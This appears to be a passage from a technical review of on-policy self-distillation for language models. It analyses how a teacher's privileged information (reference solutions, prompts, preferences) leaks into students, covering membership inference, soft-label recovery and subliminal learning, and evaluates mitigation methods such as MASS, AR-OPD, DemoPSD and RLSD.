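Training a separate student for every kind of hidden information takes a lot of compute. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* looked for measurements that researchers could make before training to predict how well each kind would work. It tested 16 kinds, including records of successful attempts, summaries, lists of reusable skills and checklists. It trained three Qwen3 students on each of three benchmarks: ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator; AppWorld, a coding benchmark with simulated apps; and a set of customer-service tasks.

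The obvious measurement is the teacher's benefit, meaning its success rate with the hidden information minus its success rate without it. Another is the size of the shift in the probabilities of the student's own tokens:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \left|\ln \frac{p_S(y_t)}{p_T(y_t)}\right|\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in an attempt. The third, called the error-step contrast, measures whether the teacher lowers these probabilities most where the student goes wrong. A separate model first marks the mistaken steps in failed attempts. Suppose that the student gave a token in such a step a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.05. The drop is $\ln(0.6/0.05)$, or 2.48 nats. If the average drop at the same step in all attempts at that task is 0.50, the contrast is 1.98.

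The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and the students' results, across the nine combinations of student and benchmark.

| Measurement | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's benefit | −0.56 | 0.96 |
| Size of the shift | −0.84 | 0.95 |
| Error-step contrast | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The size of the shift had a strong positive correlation in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was a thinking model on the customer-service tasks, where it already solved 88.9% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. A large shift may have overwritten behaviour that worked. Only the error-step contrast had a positive correlation in every case, though the weakest was close to zero.

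To find out why the teacher's benefit from hidden information can mislead, the study changed ALFWorld so that finishing a task revealed a key, and the score depended only on submitting that key. With just the key in its prompt, the untrained model scored 98.1%. But a student trained with a teacher that saw the key did no better on new tasks than before training. When the teacher saw a record of a successful attempt instead, replacing the correct key in it with a false one cut the teacher's benefit by 25 points but barely changed the student's result. Replacing the record with one from another task of the same type nearly halved the student's result, to 45.0%.

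The key alone would not help, for two reasons. The student would almost never write the key, as with the four-digit code in the earlier example, so a reverse-KL loss on sampled tokens barely transmits it. Each task also had its own key, so remembering one would be useless on the next. The test does not show whether the student remembered any keys from training.

The study then used the measurements to choose the hidden information for each training task. Choosing by error-step contrast worked better than choosing at random when the candidates came from several sources, and it helped most when they included failed attempts. It made no difference when all the candidates were successful attempts by one strong model. Choosing by the size of the shift did badly when the candidates included failed attempts, because those shifted the probabilities most.

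The teacher's benefit from hidden information can help predict what the student learns. In the physics experiment, Ran and colleagues tried to predict which of 65 phenomena a student would learn by distillation. They paired each phenomenon the student learned with each one it did not, and the teacher's accuracy with the formula was higher for the learned phenomenon in about 86% of pairs. The student's success rate before training was a weaker predictor, at 62%. For reinforcement learning without a teacher, the order was reversed, with 51% for the teacher's accuracy and 89% for the student's success rate. A teacher can copy a key without doing the task, but it has to apply a formula to get the right number, and the student can learn from how it does so.

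## What can be recovered from the student afterwards

A student can retain details that do not improve its accuracy, and testing it on new questions does not reveal them. Finding them requires examining the trained student itself. Researchers have looked for three kinds of trace: signs that a particular record was in the training data, facts the teacher had memorised, and the teacher's preferences.

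### Which records the teacher saw

A membership inference test estimates whether a model's training data included a given record. Lu and colleagues developed one for students whose teachers had hidden information, where a record is a question and its reference answer. The person running the test already has both and learns only whether the record was in the training set. That alone can be sensitive, as in the earlier example of a patient's record.

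The usual score for such a test is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The simplest test measures the model's loss on the reference answer, since ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on the texts it uses. But a distilled student never trains on the reference answer. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on mathematics, this test had an AUROC of only 0.516. The average loss on the student's own answers was no better, at 0.502.

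Lu and colleagues' own test, Leaky, compares the student with eight reference models that trained in the same way on other records. The student first writes eight answers to the question, with the reference answer in its prompt. The student and the reference models then score every token of these answers without seeing the reference answer. The gap for token $y_t$ is

$$d_t = \ln p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \max_k \ln p_k(y_t)$$

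where $p_k$ is the probability under reference model $k$. A positive gap means that the student finds the token more likely than any model that trained without the record. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the highest reference model gives it 0.3, the gap is 0.69. The final score is the average gap, with negative gaps reduced to 4% of their size. In the mathematics experiment, only 7.08% of tokens had positive gaps, which explains why an average over all tokens hides the signal.

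The main experiment covered fifteen students, made by training five models on each of three subjects: mathematics, medical questions and programming. Each student's teacher was a larger model from the same family and saw the reference answers. Leaky's mean AUROC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best of twelve earlier tests on each student. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, it detected 46.5% of members on average. Much of the improvement came from examining the student's own answers, since the best earlier test reached 0.826 on those answers. A version that used only the student's most likely next token, without its probabilities, still had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.85.

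Assuming one answer per record in each batch, the batch sizes and step counts imply that these students trained on each medical record about four times and on each record in the other two sets about eight times. Lu and colleagues also ran OPSD on Qwen3-1.7B, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the teacher, and tested it at several points. The comparison run used Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

| Training step | Approximate passes through the data | AUROC, OPSD | AUROC, larger teacher |
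|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 0.594 | 0.726 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.657 | 0.809 |
| 75 | 4.7 | 0.687 | 0.865 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 0.699 | 0.877 |

When a reference model took the student's place, the AUROC was between 0.490 and 0.533, so the members were not just easier to recognise in general. The rise during training fits the earlier argument that repetition lets a student memorise individual records. But the student also changes more overall as it trains, and separating these explanations would require a run with the same number of steps on fresh questions.

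Training fewer parameters made the test less accurate. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices that add a correction to them. DP-LoRA is a differentially private version that also limits how much each record can contribute to an update and adds random noise. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B, with the change in accuracy from the starting model in brackets.

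| Training | Mathematics | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.92 (+5.0 points) | 0.97 (+4.0) | 0.85 (+0.6) |
| LoRA | 0.65 (+2.5) | 0.79 (+2.5) | 0.66 (+0.1) |
| DP-LoRA | 0.49 (+1.7) | 0.50 (+0.0) | 0.51 (+0.1) |

DP-LoRA reduced the test's performance to chance, but it also removed most of the accuracy gain. Some of LoRA's apparent protection may likewise come from the student learning less.

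### Whether the trace comes from the hidden information

Lu and colleagues ran no control that separates the effect of the reference answer from that of the question, and members and non-members differ in both. If the teacher had seen only the question, the student would still have written answers to it and adjusted its predictions on them, which could leave a similar trace.

In one comparison, the student wrote its answers from the question alone, so the test did not use $r$, and the AUROC fell only from 0.916 to 0.880. Someone who knows just the question can therefore detect the record almost as well. $r$ may still have affected the trace, since the teacher saw it during training. But the result is not yet evidence of retained information in the sense used earlier, $I(\theta; R_{1:n} \mid X_{1:n})$, because that measure takes the training questions as known, so a trace of the question alone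 adds nothing to it.

The question-only control described earlier would show how much $r$ adds to the trace, and the two-solution test would show whether the trace identifies $r$.

In an older experiment with image classifiers, reported in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues trained a teacher on a private set of images and used its probabilities to label a different set for the student. They then tested whether they could tell from the student which images the teacher had trained on. For many images, the test worked almost as well on the student as on the teacher.

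In one case, researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether a picture of a red parrot was in the teacher's training set by looking at the teacher's predictions for ten other images. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to classify them as birds. A private training example can therefore detectably affect the teacher's predictions for other images. But the private data in this case had shaped the teacher's weights, whereas in OPSD the hidden information is only in the teacher's prompt.

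### Labels the student never trained on

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, showed that a student can recover facts its teacher memorised. They gave random inputs random labels, so the labels could only be learned by memorising them, and trained a teacher until it had memorised the whole set. They then trained the student on a fraction of the inputs, using the teacher's probabilities for all possible labels (called soft labels) as targets, and tested whether it could predict the correct labels of the remaining inputs.

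Ordinary labels would not help the student predict labels it hasn't seen, because each random label is independent of the others. Soft labels can help because the same weights produce all of the teacher's predictions. In a linear model with two classes and 1,600 weights, the logit is a weighted sum of 1,600 input values, so each logit the student sees gives it one linear equation for the teacher's weights. In one experiment, the teacher memorised about 2,000 labels and the student saw the logits for 80% of them, slightly more than 1,600. That was enough to solve for the weights, and the student got at least 99% of the other labels right. Such a teacher can memorise at most about two random labels per weight, and the student needs one logit per weight, so the student must see at least half of the data for full recovery.

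The same effect appeared in a language model. A GPT-2 teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with one of 1,000 random labels, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Share of sequences the student trained on | Accuracy on the other sequences |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

The effect depends strongly on the temperature $\tau$, which divides the logits before the softmax. If one label's logit is 10 below the highest, its probability is 0.005% of the top label's at $\tau = 1$ and 37% at $\tau = 10$. Both extremes destroy the information, because a very low temperature reduces the target to a single label and a very high one makes all labels almost equally likely. The GPT-2 experiment used $\tau = 20$.

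When a task has a real rule, temperature can affect whether the student recovers the teacher's memorised answers or learns the rule itself. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small transformer on 30% of all sums modulo 113 and stopped after it had memorised the answers but before it had learned to add. At $\tau = 10$, students trained on enough of its soft labels correctly answered other sums that the teacher had memorised but the students had not seen. On sums the teacher had never seen, they did as badly as the teacher. At $\tau = 0.1$, the student no longer depended on the teacher and could learn to add by itself, given enough data. Jagielski and colleagues found a milder effect in the same direction when they lowered the temperature from 4 to 0.1, which cut detections of the teacher's training images by a factor of about 4 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

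Small label values mattered too. In a network with 100 classes, Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest values in every soft label to zero. Zeroing just one of the 100 values severely impaired recovery where the student would otherwise have matched the teacher, and zeroing 10 or 50 made it worse. When they zeroed one class's entry in the labels of examples from all other classes, held-out accuracy fell for that class but stayed almost normal for the rest. Leaving out the class's own examples did much less harm, as long as its entries in the other labels remained.

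They suggest that keeping only the top $k$ values may prevent this kind of transfer. But the experiment probably overstates the protection. A zero trains the student to treat the label as impossible, although at $\tau = 20$ even the smallest values can be a sizeable share of the largest. The truncated losses described earlier avoid training the student on such false values by leaving those entries out or combining them into one total.

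This mechanism does not carry over directly to OPSD. A frozen OPSD teacher has a question's solution in its prompt only while it scores that question, so its predictions on one question contain no information about the solution to another. But if the same long system prompt accompanies every question, as in context distillation, the teacher's predictions on some questions may reflect facts from the prompt that matter only for others. A student could then learn facts that no training question asked about.

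### A preference passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a teacher's trait to a student through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The teacher is given a prompt in which it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any output containing anything else. A student fine-tuned on these lists, without the prompt, becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

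*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trait can also come from fine-tuning the teacher instead of prompting it, and that numbers, code and written reasoning can all carry it. The prompt is the same for every question, as in context distillation, so the mutual information gap is zero.

Students in the main experiments trained on sampled text. Many samples together approximate the teacher's probabilities, so these experiments don't show whether the transfer depends on those probabilities. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) therefore had the teacher always write its most likely token, and the preference still passed to the student. They traced the transfer to a small number of "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared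 when these tokens were left out of training. This agrees with the earlier example, in which a top-1 label reveals $r$ only where $r$ changes the teacher's first choice.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The effect is most reliable when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved that in this case a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs either moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it no further away. A short calculation shows why. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \Delta$ and the student's $\theta_0$, with $\Delta$ small. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how much each logit changes with each weight. The teacher's logits then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and the student's first step has the direction

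$$F\Delta, \qquad F = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)J$$

where $p$ is the student's next-token distribution. The component of this step along $\Delta$ is proportional to

$$\Delta^\top F \Delta = \mathrm{Var}_{v \sim p}\big[(J\Delta)_v\big] \ge 0$$

A variance cannot be negative, whatever the text is about. If the student started from different weights, its $J$ would differ and the calculation would not apply.

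Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's prompt acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of its learned preference. The same vector has different effects in different models, which would explain why transfer between them usually fails. In tests with 16 animals, the student learned no preference for the four whose vectors had no effect on the original model's stated preference.

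A shared starting point isn't always necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a broad range of subjects. A shared starting point isn't always sufficient either. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, and in Qwen2.5-7B the effect depended heavily on the training set-up. The untrained model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. They then trained it with LoRA, which adds a correction to the model's weights. The rank sets how many independent directions that correction can use. The figure was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Removing the default system prompt at test time cut the rank-32 figure to 12.9%. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

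LoRA weakened the traces of individual records in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but the transfer of animal preferences depended on LoRA. This is possibly because separate records need many different changes to the weights, while a preference needs only one, which a low-rank update can easily hold.

But some kinds of subliminal transfer do not require LoRA. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained all the weights of Pythia-410M. The teacher had learned to favour one word, such as "seven", and the student was trained to match the teacher's predictions on random text, with that word left out of the loss. The student's probability for the word still rose from 0.00007 to about 0.5. It picked up the preference through related words such as "eight" and "nine", which the model represents similarly, so raising the probability of one tends to raise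 the others. When Madl also left out the 100 most closely related tokens, the probability reached only 0.03. The teacher and student do not need to start from the same weights for this kind of transfer, because separately trained models arrange related words in similar ways.

### Full distributions and sampled tokens again

In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare what a student retains when it trains on the teacher's full distribution with what it retains when it trains on only the sampled token. Both versions used the same text. The teacher was a model with a known steering vector for an animal preference, and the student learned its own vector from the teacher's number lists while everything else in the model stayed frozen. The researchers measured retention by how closely the student's vector pointed in the same direction as the teacher's.

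The student recovered the direction almost perfectly from a few hundred lists when trained on full distributions, but much less accurately when trained on sampled tokens, even after tens of thousands of lists. Yet the average gradients of the two versions pointed in almost the same direction at the start of training.

The explanation is that number lists are much more sensitive to some parts of the vector than to others. Suppose the teacher's vector is (1, 1), and the sensitivities of the two parts, which are the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $F$, are 1 and 0.01. The first step then points along (1, 0.01) and almost ignores the second part. Further training with full distributions gradually restores it. Sampled tokens add random error, and correcting for the low sensitivity magnifies that error. With $N$ tokens, the final error in each part has a standard deviation of

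$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda N}}$$

For 400 tokens, the error is 0.05 in the first part and 0.5 in the second. Reducing the second error to 0.05 would take 40,000 tokens. These must come from new samples rather than more passes over the same one, because a sample's error is fixed once the teacher has written the text. Chen and colleagues found that new answers to the same prompts worked as well as answers to new prompts.

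Two training targets with the same average gradient can leave very different amounts of usable information in a student trained on limited data. This complicates the earlier prediction that, if leakage follows the average gradient, sampled tokens would leak about as much as full distributions. Sampling noise may considerably reduce the leakage.

A student can still acquire a teacher's strong preference by training only on the teacher's most likely token. In Madl's experiment, the favoured word's average probability reached 0.51 with this training, compared with 0.55 when the student trained on full distributions. Madl's teacher preferred the word strongly enough to change which tokens were most likely, while Chen and colleagues kept their steering vector small. The two studies also measure different things, since a student can acquire a preference without reproducing the teacher's vector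 exactly.

### Records, facts and dispositions

These experiments differ in what they recover and in how closely they resemble OPSD.

| Experiment | What someone can recover | Where the teacher holds it | Source of the training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Whether a known record was in the training data | Prompt | Student's own answers |
| Behrens and Zdeborová | Labels of inputs the student never saw | Weights | Fixed dataset |
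| Subliminal learning | A general preference | Prompt or weights | Usually the teacher's text |

The amounts of information also differ greatly. Membership is a yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit per record. In the GPT-2 experiment, each label was chosen at random from 1,000 and so contains almost 10 bits. By Fano's inequality, which relates errors to information, 65.2% accuracy means that the student held at least 5.6 bits per label on average, or about 6,700 bits for the 1,200 sequences it had not seen. Identifying which of 16 animals a teacher prefers takes only 4 bits for the whole training run, but that preference can affect every answer about animals.

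Only the soft-label experiment shows that a student can retain many separate facts, and its teacher had them in its weights. Lu and colleagues tested the right kind of teacher but did not isolate $r$. A general disposition is the easiest of the three for OPSD to pass on, because teacher and student start as the same model by design and the instructions around the solution are the same for every question. Madl's closest test suggests that a disposition can pass even though the student writes its own text in OPSD, which could have blocked a signal that depends on the teacher's choice of words. When the training text came from the model the student started as, instead of random tokens, the word preference still passed, though the effect was about 2.3 times weaker.

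## Methods for reducing the transfer

Researchers have tried to reduce the transfer in two main ways. Some change the target so that it depends less on $r$. Others go back to reinforcement learning and use the teacher only to set the weight of each token in an answer. Most of these methods raise accuracy, but few of the papers test whether less hidden information reaches the student.

### Averaging over versions of the reference

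The most direct remedy is to train the student on the average teacher, by averaging the teacher's predictions over many correct solutions to each question. This would remove the $r$-specific deviation, but most training sets have one verified solution per question, and more are expensive to obtain.

Liu, Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, create variety from a single solution. They split it into spans at the punctuation marks, hide each span with some probability, and repeat this to get $K$ masked versions $r_1, \dots, r_K$. The target is the average of the teacher's predictions:

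$$\hat p(v) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_T(v \mid x, r_k, \hat y_{<t})$$

They prove that this average leaves out the mutual information between the mask and the next token. The proof is the same as for the OPSD loss, with the mask in place of $r$. But ordinary OPSD masks nothing, so this mutual information is already zero there. Averaging removes only the variation that masking introduced, and the result still depends on the one solution that is being masked.

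Any protection must come from hiding the spans. In the example with two solutions, suppose a single span reveals whether the solution is algebraic, and the teacher gives A a probability of 0.5 when that span is hidden. At a masking rate of 0.3, which worked best in the paper's tests, the target for A is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$ with the algebraic solution and 0.22 with the geometric one. The mutual information gap falls from 0.531 to 0.240 bits. In a real solution, several spans would often reveal the same thing, so hiding one would help less.

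MASS also reduces the loss at positions where the masked versions differ too much for their average to be reliable, and it moves the masking rate of the most influential spans towards one half. On a 2025 contest, Qwen3-4B scored 68.3% with OPSD, 70.8% with averaging alone and 73.9% with both additions. The contest has 30 questions, so each gain is less than one question.

Liu and colleagues also compared the teacher's support for the solution in its prompt with its support for a different correct solution. A single mask barely changed the difference, while averaging over several masks substantially raised support for the other solution. They also counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in the student's output. These became steadily rarer under OPSD, but under MASS they declined slightly and then recovered. A teacher with an incomplete solution may still express uncertainty, so masking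 could reduce a tendency to write without it that averaging over complete solutions would preserve. Neither comparison measures what the student retained about a particular solution.

*AVSD* (Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines different kinds of hidden information about the same question. For mathematics, one teacher sees the full solution, another its opening steps and a third only the final answer. The method starts from $A^G$, the average of the three teachers' log-ratios for a token (in nats), and adds part of a correction:

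$$\hat A(v) = A^G(v) + \lambda(v)\,J(v)$$

$J$ is the log of the teachers' ordinary average probability minus the log of their geometric mean. It is large when one teacher gives a token a much higher probability than the others do. The factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when the teachers disagree about the direction or when $J$ is large compared with $A^G$.

For example, suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the three teachers give it 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05. The teachers' ordinary average is 0.3, so training on it would raise the token's probability. But $A^G$ is −0.46, $J$ is 0.87 and $\lambda$ is 0.12, which gives a total of −0.36, so AVSD lowers the probability, as training on either of the two teachers that agree would.

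This protects against the quirks of one kind of reference, but it does little to keep information that the references share from reaching the student. The full solution and the final answer both contain the answer, so two of the three teachers will support it, and their agreement isn't evidence that the student could have worked it out.

On Qwen3-8B, *AVSD* raised average accuracy across three mathematics contests to 64.0%, compared with 60.8% for OPSD. On Qwen3-4B, training on the ordinary average alone did almost as well, scoring 1.7 points below the full method.

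### Scaling down part of the solution's effect

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, divides the teacher's influence into a part that the student should be able to follow and a part that depends on knowing how the solution ends. The method, Anchored Residual On-Policy Distillation (AR-OPD), uses one teacher that sees the first half of the solution without the final answer and one that sees all of it:

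$$\ln q_\lambda(v) = \ln q_{\text{half}}(v) + \lambda\big[\ln q_{\text{full}}(v) - \ln q_{\text{half}}(v)\big] - C$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\lambda = 0$ the student learns from the half-informed teacher, and with $\lambda = 1$ from the fully informed one. The default is $\lambda = 0.6$.

The term in brackets is the residual. Multiplying a quantity by $\lambda$ multiplies its variance by $\lambda^2$, so

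$$\mathrm{Var}_r\big[0.6\,(\ln q_{\text{full}} - \ln q_{\text{half}})\big] = 0.36\,\mathrm{Var}_r\big[\ln q_{\text{full}} - \ln q_{\text{half}}\big]$$

This 64% reduction applies to log-probabilities, while the $r$-specific deviation depends on probabilities. Suppose the half-informed teacher gives A a probability of 0.5 and the fully informed one gives it 0.9 or 0.1. The log-odds shrink from ±2.20 to ±1.32, so the target probability of A becomes 0.79 or 0.21. The deviation's mean squared length falls from 0.32 to 0.167, or 52% of its original value.

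AR-OPD also reduces only the information that the second half of the solution adds. A solution usually shows in its first lines whether it is algebraic. When it does, both teachers give A a probability of 0.9, so the residual is zero and the target stays at 0.9. AR-OPD is therefore better suited to protecting final answers than choices of method.

Zhang is unusual in counting leakage in the trained student. A set of rules flagged answers that mentioned an unavailable solution, used cues from outside the prompt or were certain of a result without deriving it. About 5,000 answers to new problems at each of 21 checkpoints gave these counts:

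| Method | Average count | Count at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution as target | 12.95 | 23 |
| AR-OPD | 7.52 | 18 |

The paper emphasises the 21.7% reduction at the last checkpoint, but that is a difference of five answers and could easily be chance. The 42% lower average is better evidence. Both final counts are well above their averages, which suggests that AR-OPD slows the rise in leakage without stopping it. Training went through the problems only once, so the leakage is more likely to reflect general habits than memorised solutions.

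Over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.3% with AR-OPD, 67.9% with the full solution as target and 65.2% with half of it. The mathematics results need some caution because the main comparison gives AR-OPD 74.6% on one benchmark and 57.5% on another, but no single $\lambda$ in the paper's separate test of that parameter produced both scores. At 0.8 the scores were 74.6% and 55.0%, and at 0.6 they were 71.6% and 57.5%. The full-solution target scored 71.8% and 55.0% in the same test, so the default $\lambda$ had no clear advantage.

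### Following the teacher less where it disagrees

*DemoPSD* treats disagreement between teacher and student as a sign that the teacher is relying on $r$. Its target is a weighted geometric mean of the two:

$$q(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1-\alpha}\, p_S(v)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 2\alpha_{\max}\big[\sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big]$$

Here $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between teacher and student, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive the gate is. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ rises from 1/2 towards 1, so $\alpha$ is zero when the models agree and approaches $\alpha_{\max}$ when they differ strongly.

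The paper proves that this method multiplies what it calls the leakage rate by $(1-\alpha)^2$ at each position. The experiments set $\alpha_{\max}$ to 0.15, so the reduction can't exceed 28%. The average $\alpha$ was between 0.033 and 0.055, which gives a reduction of about 7% to 11%. The leakage rate is the squared log-ratio between teacher and student, so it also includes anything useful that the teacher adds under every $r$ and can't distinguish those corrections from leaks.

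The gate mainly delays the student's approach to the teacher. The student's prediction in the formula comes from a slow moving average of its weights, so the target gets closer to the teacher as the student learns. Suppose a question always comes with the same solution, the teacher stays fixed and $\alpha$ is 0.15. If the student reaches its target before the average catches up, it covers 85% of the distance to the teacher in log-odds. Once the average catches up and the student reaches the new target, it has covered 98%.

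The table applies these targets to two earlier examples. In one, the solution determines whether the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. In the other, $r$ is a four-digit code, and the student gives it a probability of 0.0001. The table's values apply when one span contains the relevant information, that span is in the second half of the reference, and a teacher without the span makes the same predictions as the student.

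| Target | Probability of A, algebraic solution | Squared deviation | Probability of the right code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the full reference | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Average over masks, 30% hidden | 0.78 | 0.157 | 0.63 |
| AR-OPD, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 0.79 | 0.167 | 0.086 |
| DemoPSD, $\alpha = 0.15$ | 0.87 | 0.268 | 0.62 |
| Average over every possible $r$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Masking and AR-OPD give almost the same protection in the first example but very different protection in the second. An ordinary average keeps any token that some of the teachers strongly support. Liu and colleagues want this property because it preserves alternative ways to solve a problem, but it also preserves a secret that most of the masked versions reveal. AR-OPD multiplies probabilities, so a token needs some support from the less informed teacher as well. DemoPSD multiplies them too, but 0.15 is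 too small an exponent to do much. (Its loss is a reverse KL, however, which gives little weight to a code the student would hardly ever write.)

*DemoPSD* uses accuracy on unfamiliar science questions as a proxy for leakage in the student, which it doesn't measure directly. Students trained on one set of science questions took a harder graduate-level test in three subjects. They averaged 54.4% with DemoPSD and 46.5% with SDPO, whose accuracy peaked early and then fell. On questions like those used in training, DemoPSD averaged 65.1% and SDPO 63.4%, with DemoPSD's $\beta$ set to the best value for each subject. The proxy can't distinguish less leakage from slower training, so an SDPO run with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would be a useful comparison.

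Other methods use different signals to decide when the student should follow the teacher. *DemoPSD* cites EGRSD, which uses the teacher's entropy, and HDPO, which distils only on questions where every attempt by the student failed.

### Using the teacher only to weight tokens

Yang and colleagues conclude from their analysis of OPSD that the teacher should not be a target at all. Their alternative, RLSD, builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. It works as follows:

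1. The model writes eight answers to each question without seeing $r$.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward $R$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage is $A = (R - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards.
3. The same model, now with the correct final answer in its prompt, scores every token: $\Delta_t = \ln p_T(y_t) - \ln p_S(y_t)$.
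4. Each token gets a weight $w_t = e^{\Delta_t}$ if the answer was right and $w_t = e^{-\Delta_t}$ if it was wrong.
5. The update for each token uses the advantage $\hat A_t = A\,[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t, 0.8, 1.2)]$, where "clip" limits the weight to the range from 0.8 to 1.2.

In plain GRPO, every token in an answer has the same advantage. In RLSD, tokens that the teacher supports get more of the credit in right answers and less of the blame in wrong ones. Suppose two of the eight answers to "What is 17 × 6?" are right, which gives each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58. One wrong answer contains "60 + 36 = 96", where the student gave "36" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.1. The token's weight is 0.4/0.1 = 4, which RLSD caps at 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the advantage for "36" is −0.64, while a token that the teacher strongly supports gets −0.52, so training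 lowers the probability of both tokens but pushes "36" down more.

Because $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, the teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10%. $\lambda$ falls to zero over the first 50 steps, after which the method is plain GRPO. The table gives average accuracy over five visual reasoning benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.49% | – |
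| OPSD | 52.49% | $10^{-5}$ |
| SDPO | 52.74% | $10^{-5}$ |
| GRPO with an added OPSD loss | 52.91% | $10^{-6}$ |
| GRPO | 53.86% | $10^{-6}$ |
| RLSD | 56.18% | $10^{-6}$ |

RLSD's result after 200 steps was also better than GRPO's after 400. A lead of 2.3 points is a lot for such a mild change to a quarter of the training, and the paper reports no repeated runs. When *CEPO* trained smaller models on geometry problems, RLSD was 1.1 points ahead of GRPO on a 4B model. On a 2B model, its five scores average 41.0%, slightly below GRPO's 41.2%. (The paper prints 40.05% for RLSD, which doesn't match the scores.)

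The comparison with OPSD doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule either, because OPSD's teacher received full solutions while RLSD's received only the final answer, and the learning rates also differed.

### Whether RLSD closes the channel

Yang and colleagues claim that RLSD is structurally immune to leakage. According to their theorem, patterns from $r$ have no mathematical pathway into the direction of the parameter updates. They give three reasons: the reward alone determines whether training raises or lowers a token's probability, only tokens that the student wrote contribute to the gradient, and clipping limits the teacher's influence.

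The statement about signs is correct, since the factor that multiplies $A$ is always positive. But the hidden information can change the direction of an update without changing any sign, because an answer's update is a weighted sum of one gradient vector per token, and its direction also depends on the sizes of the weights. For example, two tokens might have gradients that are equally long and at right angles. If one $r$ gives them weights of 1.1 and 0.9, and another $r$ gives them 0.9 and 1.1, the two sums point 11 degrees apart.

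The paper concludes that leakage is unavoidable when the target is the student's top-1 token, even though $r$ then affects only the size of each position's contribution. It also notes that the weight in this case is mathematically identical to RLSD's ratio. RLSD adds clipping and takes its signs from the reward, but its weights still depend on $r$.

The effect also survives averaging over many answers. Return to the example with two solutions, and suppose the teacher has the algebraic one. The student picks A or B with equal probability, and both lead to a right answer half the time. Plain GRPO then has no average effect on the choice. In RLSD, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $A = \pm 1$, the advantages are:

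| Token written | Advantage if the answer is right | Advantage if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | −1.1 |

Writing A changes A's logit in proportion to $0.5\hat A$, and writing B changes it in proportion to $-0.5\hat A$. Averaged over the two tokens, the change is $0.5 \times 0.55 - 0.5 \times 0.45 = +0.05$ for right answers and $0.5 \times (-0.45) + 0.5 \times 0.55 = +0.05$ for wrong answers. RLSD therefore moves the student towards the teacher's route, although the reward favours neither. With the geometric solution, the change would be −0.05.

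The corresponding change in OPSD is 0.4, so the squared length of the $r$-specific deviation is 64 times smaller in RLSD. The deviation in RLSD becomes zero after step 50. RLSD greatly reduces the transfer, but some hidden information can still reach the student.

Some of RLSD's protection comes from its choice of hidden information. In this example the teacher had a full solution, but RLSD's actual teacher has only the final answer. Both solutions share that answer, so the teacher couldn't reveal which one was in the dataset. OPSD would get the same protection if its teacher also had only the final answer.

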